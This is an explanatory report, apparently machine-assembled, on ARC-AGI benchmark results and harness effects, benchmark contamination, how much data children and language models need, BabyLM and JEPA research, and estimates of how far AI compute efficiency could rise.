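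The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, and the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third.

| Version | Released | What the solver must do | Human results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Find one rule from a few pairs of grids | Two testers solved 97% and 98% of the private puzzles |
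| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Combine several rules, or apply one in many steps | Testers solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, and at least two people solved every puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Work out how to win an unfamiliar game without instructions | At least two of ten testers completed every game |

Any ARC-AGI-3 game that fewer than two testers completed went back to its developer for changes. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't mean that a typical person completes every game.

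In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo an action or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, form a model of how actions change the grid, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level it is

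(human actions / machine actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median among testers who completed that level. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, so a player who matches the human baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

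OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games by this measure.

### How the scores rose

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers increased the scale of their language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 20% to about 34%. Larger gains came from systems that adapt to each puzzle while working on it, either by adjusting their weights or by reasoning at length before they answer. A preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 88% on the same test in late 2024. A few months later, the released version of o3 scored 3.0% on the new ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet, Knoop and colleagues regard scores below 5% as noise.

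| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of that year's competition | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
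| By October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |

The first announcement of ARC-AGI-3 gave a top score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation then compared machines with the second-best of ten testers, a stricter standard than it uses now.

Costs have varied more than scores. The o3 preview cost an estimated $20,000 per puzzle when it scored 88%, and $200 per puzzle when it scored 76%. NVARC scored 24% on the harder version at 20 cents per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Efficiency matters for a test based on Chollet's definition, although that definition puts learning from little experience first and treats computing costs as a possible refinement.

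Astra's 62.7% score cost $26,098 for the 55 games in the set, or about $475 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, mostly for their time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* estimates that the energy a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

### The same model with better software

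Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games on the same day. The scores differed because the runs used different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model each frame of the game, returns its moves and manages its memory.

The standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In July, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly with it. The model reasons privately before each move, but the harness discarded this reasoning after the move, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. With the same weights, the model's score on the public games rose from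 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its second harness, the "provider adapter", uses OpenAI's memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did much better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper, at $18,817 for the best run. TNW warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because Sol earned its score in the standard harness. In that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

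A harness can also contain the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying a few public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Here the skill came largely from the people who designed the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. OpenAI's memory features are such settings, so the 99.9% measures an ability that Astra has but can't fully use in the standard harness.

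The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to win with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human testers could remember their earlier thoughts from one move to the next.

Software of this sort has been improving models for years. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, reviewed techniques such as tools, better prompts and programs that guide a model through a task. Most of the techniques improved models as much as using more than five times the training computation would have, and some as much as using more than twenty times. Those figures come from models that have long been replaced, so they can't be applied to Astra. But they already implied that a model's score in one harness is a lower limit on what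 it can do.

### How Astra played

In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's staff had expected that even a machine that could finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. They now say that a leading model tends either to fail to grasp how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

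Astra's notes in the standard harness give some idea of how it did this. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and the order of moves to make. In a separate test, where it could also run code, it wrote a program for a maze game that checked its predictions against what happened. In the terms used for the robot cleaner, this is the second strength of internal model, a rule for how actions change the state. Othello-GPT acquired its model from millions of games, while Astra had to build one for each new game as it played. The notes and code don't show whether Astra has the third strength, the ability to work out what would have happened after a different move, because a player can win these games without it.

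### Contaminated tests

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can model complex systems, and they do not accept rising test scores as evidence against them. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that a model has to repair. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that their training data contained test material (contamination). Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a successor that keeps some of its material private, compared with over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also harder.

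They attribute the pattern to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. But they concede that a compromised test doesn't show that the ability is missing.

Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss ARC, and some of their points apply to it better than others. Faulty marking is unlikely to have raised the scores, because at least two people completed every game and the game's own program determines when a level is won. Any faults like those OpenAI found would mostly make models look worse than they are.

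Leaked answers are a greater risk, but still a limited one. The foundation keeps 110 of its 135 games hidden. It used 55 of these to test Astra, a commercial model that runs on its owner's computers, so the company could in theory record the games. The foundation reserves the other 55 for a competition whose entrants must publish their programs. ARC-AGI-1 was less well protected. Over four years, competitors received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles and could use those scores to adjust their programs.

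The most serious problem is practice on similar tasks. A company can have a model generate millions of ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. ARC files represent colours as numbers. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues call this a new form of contamination in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By the standard of Chollet's 2019 paper, some of the skill behind the scores above 90% came from practice on similar tasks rather than an ability to learn new ones.

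The foundation made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, but practice with the format may still help. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a game that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Astra also appeared months after the format became public, so practice could explain part of its score. If the hidden games are as different as the foundation claims, practice can't explain the whole score, because the player still has to discover each game's rules.

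### When a predicted barrier falls

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, could meaningfully approach ARC. The systems that later succeeded are neural networks, but they reason or adapt at length before answering, so whether he was wrong depends on what counts as the same technique. According to the foundation's paper, language models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

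Later predictions have fared worse. In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained science fiction, and that closing the efficiency gap on the first two versions of the test would take new science. In March, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributed neural networks' difficulty with ARC to their architecture, which does not by itself produce systematic reasoning. The paper allows that added techniques can supply what the architecture lacks, and its defenders could count reasoning before answering among them. But then the architecture is no longer a reason to expect failure, since developers can keep adding techniques.

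Astra's success at the games is a counterexample to the claim that neural networks can't work out unfamiliar rules from a few observations, even if practice on similar games helped. It doesn't refute arguments that predicted failure at something else. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on constantly renewed tests that developers can't optimise for, because such tests contain material absent from the machines' training. The hidden games come fairly close to that description, and Astra completed nearly all of the 55 it played. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these games have fixed rules and that, in their view, the open world does not.

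The foundation designs each version of ARC around tasks that people can do and current machines cannot, so machines score near zero on a new version almost by design. Neither the 0.50% score in March 2026 nor the 99.9% score measures how much of human intelligence machines have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet noted in 2019 that nobody had established how well success on ARC predicts success at other things.

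ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games are deterministic, with fixed goals and a definite end. For its next tests, the foundation is considering open-ended innovation, where a program cannot simply check whether the player has reached the last level.

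## A child and a language model: how much data each needs

GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in about half as many moves as the human baseline, but it had already learned from far more text than any person could read. Chollet defines intelligence as skill divided by prior knowledge and experience, so judging a model's intelligence requires knowing how much of both it has had. A large language model gets about 200,000 times as many words as a child, but a four-year-old has received slightly more bytes of data than the model.

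### Counting in words

BabyLM is a yearly contest in which researchers train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. By age 12, the child has heard 24 to 84 million words, which the organisers round up to 100 million. That figure is a high estimate for speech but leaves out reading, and how much adults speak to a child can vary tenfold or more between cultures and social groups.

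*World Models*, LeCun's slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, gives a language model's typical training set as 30 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion words. That is 200,000 times the child's 100 million words, a difference of 5.3 orders of magnitude. Someone who read 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read the training set.

This ratio does not measure sample efficiency, because the child and the model end up with different skills. A model trained on 20 trillion words can discuss tax law and write software, and no 12-year-old can do all that. Nobody knows how few words a model would need to talk only as well as a 12-year-old. Comparing the model with an adult is a little fairer. A person who read nine hours a day for sixty years would get through 3 billion words, and the model is trained on almost 7,000 times as many. The model also covers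 more subjects than that person could, so even this figure overstates the gap in sample efficiency.

### Counting in bytes

LeCun prefers to count everything that reaches a child's eyes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years. Some 2 million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain, and he assumes that each carries about one byte a second, so

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 bytes

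The model's 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, come to 0.9 × 10^14 bytes.

| Learner | Words | Bytes of language | Bytes of vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child by age four | At most 28 million | About 130 million | 110 trillion |
| Language model | 20 trillion | 90 trillion | Not counted |

The child seems to need little data when we count words, which leaves out vision, but not when we count bytes, almost all of which come from vision. The word count is the right measure of how much language a learner needs to learn a language. The byte count is a broader measure that covers all the data a learner takes in, but it is a fair comparison only if a byte from the eye is worth as much as a byte of text.

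Raw byte counts probably overstate how much a child can learn from what it sees. By LeCun's estimate, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes, nearly as much as all the speech it hears in four years, but learns almost nothing from them. If 99% of the visual data were redundant, the child would have about a trillion bytes left, only 1% of what the model reads. Text is also redundant, so a fair comparison would reduce both figures. Some redundancy is useful, though, because a learner can predict one part of its data from another only if the two are related.

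Blind children are a harder test for the byte count because they learn to speak without any of these visual data. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman reported in 1985 that blind children's language, after some early delays, developed much like that of sighted children. One blind girl understood "look" to mean exploring something with her hands. LeCun answers in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that "for blind children, it's touch". But far fewer nerve fibres carry touch than sight, so his method of counting would give these children far fewer bytes. A person therefore doesn't need 10^14 bytes of sensory data to reach human intelligence. Touch may still support a weaker version of his view, because a child who handles things can learn what its actions do, even if that takes few bytes.

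### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun concludes from the byte count that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text", as IBM quotes him. He reasons that if a child and a model receive similar amounts of data, the model must be getting the wrong kind. In Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). His claim is about method, since his slides state that machines will eventually surpass people.

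His favourite evidence is what machines can't do. A 10-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without training, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. Language models can pass the bar exam, yet nobody can buy a robot that does the housework or a car that drives itself anywhere in any conditions. At a conference in July 2026, he said that machines could not do what a 10-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do" (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026)). He also has money at stake, because his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion in March to build an alternative to language models (Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026)).

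The examples describe today's robots fairly, but they don't support his conclusion as strongly as he wants. The 17-year-old has spent 17 years seeing, moving and riding in cars, so the 20 hours are the last stage of a long training. The argument about text also doesn't apply to the many models that now also learn from pictures and sound.

In his lecture, LeCun said that almost no AI systems that take actions can predict the outcome of those actions (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). Astra has since provided a counterexample by writing a program to predict the results of its moves in a maze game, although a maze with fixed rules is much easier to predict than a kitchen. LeCun is also cautious about his own approach. He told the same audience that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced they were on a good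 path to human-level intelligence.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun objects to how models learn as well as to what they learn from. A generative model learns by predicting its data in full, word by word or pixel by pixel. This works for text, because a network can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right, a network that predicts pixels with the smallest average error will draw a faint leaf in both places. Newer video generators avoid this blur by picking one plausible outcome, but he thinks inventing such details is a poor way to learn how the world works.

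His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In a version for robots, training works as follows:

1. A network called an encoder turns the present picture into a list of numbers, its features.
2. The encoder does the same with the next picture.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives the first list and the robot's action, and predicts the second list.
4. Training adjusts both networks to make the prediction more accurate.

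These steps alone have a loophole. An encoder that produced the same list for every picture would make every prediction perfect and the whole system useless. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, close it by adding a second term to the quantity that training reduces:

L = prediction error + λ · SIGReg

SIGReg is large when the lists for different pictures are not spread evenly in all directions, and λ sets its weight. The encoder therefore has to distinguish between pictures, but training favours distinctions that the predictor can predict. For example, the encoder can keep the position of a tree and drop the fluttering of its leaves.

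A robot can plan with such a model by encoding a picture of the goal, trying out sequences of actions inside the model, and carrying out the sequence whose predicted features come closest to those of the goal. This is the second strength of internal model, a rule for how actions change the state.

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group published in 2025, first learned from a million hours of ordinary video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. It then learned to plan for robot arms from less than 62 hours of robot video. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the arms picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. So far, JEPA has needed more data than a four-year-old, who can do much more than pick up and place objects.

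H-JEPA, a joint project of AMI and several universities from October 2026, stacks several such models. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below it. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its predicted states become subgoals for the next level down. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to cross a maze that it saw as images. A single level succeeded in 18% of attempts, two levels in 39%, three in 73% and four in 63%. The higher levels retained the ant's position but not the exact pose of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead.

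The extra levels helped less when there was no such difference in speed. In two tests where the robot had to move objects, the higher levels discarded little detail. The three-level version did badly on one of these, which involved pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were so short that it could use only 58% as much training material as the single-level version. Nearly all the tests were simulations with a fixed camera and background. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues compared the plans with recorded movements but did not have a robot carry out the plans.

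A related project, *RoboJEPA* (2026), trained models on recordings from many kinds of real robot. It found that prediction error falls in a regular way as the predictor and the amount of data grow, and that planning improves as the error falls. French Tech Journal, in *AMI + JEPA* (2026), expects other groups to try to replicate this soon. If the result holds, JEPA will improve with scale much as language models have. That wouldn't show that JEPA needs less data than other methods, and none of these experiments compared its data needs with a child's.

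### What a child starts with

The word and byte counts both leave out evolution. A child's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a language model starts with random weights. If evolution counts as earlier training, the child learns from more than either count includes.

Linguists have argued for decades about how children learn grammar from the sentences they hear. Noam Chomsky held that those sentences are compatible with infinitely many grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. Language models appear to have no such built-in constraints, so a model that learned a child's grammar from the words a child hears would weaken his argument. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed attempts to train such a model in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and found that the models generally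 score below human level on tests of syntax. They don't conclude that Chomsky was right, because the models differ from children in many other ways.

The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. A language model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Genes therefore can't contain anything like a trained network. They can specify some initial wiring, a few drives and the rules by which the brain learns. In this respect evolution is more like engineers' search for a good design than like training on data.

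Even if evolution explains the child's advantage, machines may still be able to attain it. Whatever humans have evolved for learning fits into the genome's 750 megabytes, and engineers could in principle give a machine something equivalent. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) tests a modest version of this by training a network on artificially structured data before it sees any English, Dutch or Chinese.

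### Training on a child's ration

Entrants in the BabyLM contest train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. In 2023 the winning models did better on the contest's tests than Llama 2, which had learned from trillions of words. At that time, entrants could train on the same words as many times as they liked. Since 2025 the organisers have allowed only about ten passes through the text, though Bazin and colleagues point out that a child hears each sentence only once.

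One of the tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would earn 50%. EWoK is a similar test of knowledge about the world. The 2025 results below come from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 results come from two papers by entrants, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which reported the leaderboard while the contest was still running.

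| Measure | Result with 100 million words or fewer | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average over language tasks, 2025 | 58.4 for that year's winner | 63.0 for the 2024 winner's method, 55.4 for a plain GPT-2 |
| Grammar (BLiMP), 2025 | Best models about level with a 70-billion-weight Llama | Llama trained on trillions of tokens |
| Language understanding (GLUE), 2025 | Below the same Llama | Also below human scores |
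| English grammar (BLiMP), May 2026 | 80.75%, the best in the main contest at the time | 50% for guessing |
| World knowledge (EWoK), 2026 | 59.5%, the best in the main contest | 50% for guessing |

A network trained on about as many words as a child encounters learns basic grammar about as well as one trained on trillions of words, but it learns very little about the world. Progress has also been slow. On the 2025 language tasks, no new entry in the main contest beat the method that won in 2024, and the winner of the 10-million-word contest beat that method by only one point.

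The weak score for world knowledge fits LeCun's view that children learn such things by looking and touching, but attempts to add pictures haven't confirmed it. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the only 2025 entry trained on pictures with captions did not beat the organisers' baseline models, and that no entry trained with feedback from a larger model beat the best text-only ones. However, one entry is little evidence, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for seeing a room while crawling through it. Imitating how children encounter language hasn't consistently helped either, whether by putting simple sentences before difficult ones or by training on speech addressed to children.

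A different approach is to spend more computing on each word. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) starts from the observation that computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text, and examines the best use of a fixed amount of text when computing costs nothing. The study combined four measures:

- going over the text many times
- using much larger networks
- penalising large weights, which discourages a network from memorising the text
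- training several networks separately and averaging their predictions

With 200 million tokens, the combination matched a standard method that had 5.17 times as much data, a figure extrapolated to networks of unlimited size. The researchers also trained a single network, an eighth of the size of a group, to imitate that group, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. When they trained existing models further on mathematical texts, their methods needed 17.5 times less data. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) also uses extra computing on limited data, by passing text through the same layers repeatedly.

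A 5-fold saving reduces the full ratio of 200,000 to about 39,000, and a 17.5-fold saving reduces it to about 11,000. These methods have therefore closed between 0.7 and 1.2 of the gap's 5.3 orders of magnitude. That calculation assumes the word count measures the gap accurately, but the gap is much smaller for grammar and perhaps larger for common sense, so there may be no single figure for how far machines lag behind children.

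### Slow learning and ability

Chen and colleagues, who believe that current language models are already AGI, accept that these models learn inefficiently but deny that it matters. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they say that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who took one. In the comments, the philosopher Elisa Freschi replied that the gap between a baby and a language model is too great for this comparison. She thinks the easiest explanation is that the baby recognises a pattern, while the model relies on the sheer amount of data. Another commenter, David Duffy, agreed that children learn from much less data but doubted that this makes the two kinds of learning incomparable.

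Chen and colleagues are right about skill. If a model translates a contract correctly, the translation is no worse because the model read 20 trillion words first. But whether the amount of training data matters when judging intelligence depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter, Chollet and LeCun all count quick learning as part or all of intelligence, so by their standards the second chess master was the more intelligent.

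Slow learning does little harm where data are plentiful, because a company trains a model once and can then copy it at almost no cost. It matters more when data are scarce, as with a rare disease or a language that has few speakers. Large models can partly make up for it, since after training they can learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions, as Astra did with new games. Acquiring this ability seems to require a lot of data. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models don't reliably acquire it, and cite earlier research in which the mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Training may therefore be slow partly because it produces a quick learner, much as evolution did. But a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so it loses what it learned from the examples once they are no longer in its input, while a child usually keeps some of what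 it learns.

Children show that a physical system can learn to speak and reason from 100 million words or fewer, together with what it senses and does. Learning methods that need far less data than today's are therefore possible in principle. Nobody knows which part of the child's situation matters most. It could be inherited biases, the senses, the freedom to act, or the amount of computing the brain does for each word. Choshen and colleagues note that, by some estimates, BabyLM entries use no more computation than a child has available, so a machine that computes heavily on little text does not necessarily have an unfair advantage.

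The search for such methods is becoming more urgent. Xataka cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, ten times the training set in LeCun's slides, and that models could use it up between 2026 and 2032. To improve models further once that text runs out, developers will need other kinds of data or a method that learns more from each word.

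## How much more efficient computing and learning could become

Training also uses computation, where some researchers see far more room for improvement. The most explicit estimate comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Its *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) concludes that better software, better chips and more chips could together increase AI's effective compute by a factor of 10^23, or 10^32 if people captured all the sun's energy.

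Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from software. If a new method gets the same result with half the training compute, a company with the same chips has doubled its effective compute. Forethought measures gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that it can add them rather than multiply them.

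| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 (range 9 to 15) | 5 to learn as efficiently as a human, 4 to 10 to go further |
| Chip technology | 6 | From today's chips to a physical limit on energy use |
| Chip production | 5, or 14 with all solar energy | More electricity for AI |

Only the first two rows are gains in efficiency, and together they come to 18 orders of magnitude; the last row comes from using more energy. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It also sets aside regulation and other human constraints, and thinks progress could slow long before reaching any physical limit.

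### How much computing a brain does

Forethought puts a human's lifetime learning at 10^24 FLOP. This matches the central estimate in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gives most weight to estimates of how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to perform the same tasks.

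A rough version of the calculation starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each passes on a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to process each signal, it has to perform 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith finds this range plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives a probability of less than 10% that the job requires more than 10^21. Thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so

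10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This much computing would probably be enough, given the right software. The figure is not a count of what the brain does, and Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's. He is a philosopher by training and says neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question.

### Twelve orders of magnitude from software

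The first of two steps in Forethought's software estimate compares a human with a future model it calls GPT-6. Forethought assumed that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gives a training run of 10^29 FLOP. This figure is a guess from March 2025, not a measurement of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn as much, a gap of five orders of magnitude.

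The second step asks how far a learner could improve on the brain. Forethought lists several reasons to expect a lot of room:

- The brain is very large for the amount of experience it gets.
- People spend little of their time on focused study, and much of what they study is of poor quality.
- A brain has to fit into a skull, run on food and exchange ideas through slow speech.
- Evolution searches blindly, and people differ widely in ability, so the human brain is unlikely to be the best design.

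The first reason comes from work on neural networks, where researchers found in 2022 that developers should increase a network's size and its training data in equal proportion (as recounted in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). By age 30, a person has at least 100,000 synapses for every second they have lived. A smaller brain that learned for longer might therefore get more out of the same computation.

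Forethought takes its figure for all these gains, 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Adding the first five orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The second step is mostly guesswork, and Davidson and Houlden relied on experts' guesses for some of the gains. A few of the gains can be bounded. For example, if a student spends a tenth of their waking hours studying, cutting out the rest saves at most a factor of ten, and less if seeing, playing and handling things also teach them something useful. But no known law of physics sets a minimum for the computation that learning requires, so we can't rule out a total gain of only two orders of magnitude, or one of fifteen.

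### Replacing the assumed training run with a real one

The largest published estimate for an actual training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) gave that figure in September 2025, and Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in 2026. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so larger runs may have happened since. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^29 FLOP would come around the end of 2028.

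Grok 4's training took 500 times the 10^24 FLOP assumed for a human, a gap of 2.7 orders of magnitude rather than the five Forethought used. With this smaller gap, the range for software falls from 9–15 orders to about 7–13. The brain estimate makes an even bigger difference.

| Computing power of the brain (FLOP per second) | Human learning over 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | Orders by which a 10^29 FLOP run exceeds it | Orders by which Grok 4's run exceeds it |
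|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, the low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^22 | 7 | 4.7 |
| 10^15, his central figure | 10^24 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 10^17, the high end of his range | 10^26 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 10^21, which he thinks is probably more than enough | 10^30 | −1 | −3.3 |

In the last row the sign changes because the brain would use more computation to learn than the machine does. So we can't be certain that present training methods use more computation than a brain, though on Carlsmith's central figure they do.

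Like the word counts for a child and a language model, this comparison is fair only if both learners end up equally able. The gap is wider than 2.7 orders of magnitude if Grok 4 is less able than a person, and narrower if its broad knowledge makes up for its weaknesses. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that their figure of five orders applies if AI at the level of top humans first takes 10^29 FLOP to train, but nobody knows how much it will take. They describe their totals as "very rough", and their summary gives 13 orders for software where the main text gives 12.

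### The Landauer limit

Chips have a firmer limit than software. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always costs energy. A memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, turns two possible states into one. The laws of physics don't allow the difference between those states to vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings, where it appears as heat. The smallest amount of heat per erased bit is

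E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Forethought rounds this down and converts it to FLOP:

1. One joule pays for 3 × 10^20 erasures.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, say 10 in all.
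3. The limit is therefore 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.
4. Today's chips manage about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders.

The figure for today's chips is on the high side. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule. Only newer chips working with numbers a few bits long get close to 10^13. A lower starting point would leave more room for improvement.

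Allowing only 10 erasures per operation has the opposite effect. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates, most of which erase information. With 300 erasures per operation, the limit would be 10^18 FLOP per joule, and the room for improvement would be five orders of magnitude. Switches that use little more than the Landauer minimum would also make frequent errors, because random thermal motion would flip them.

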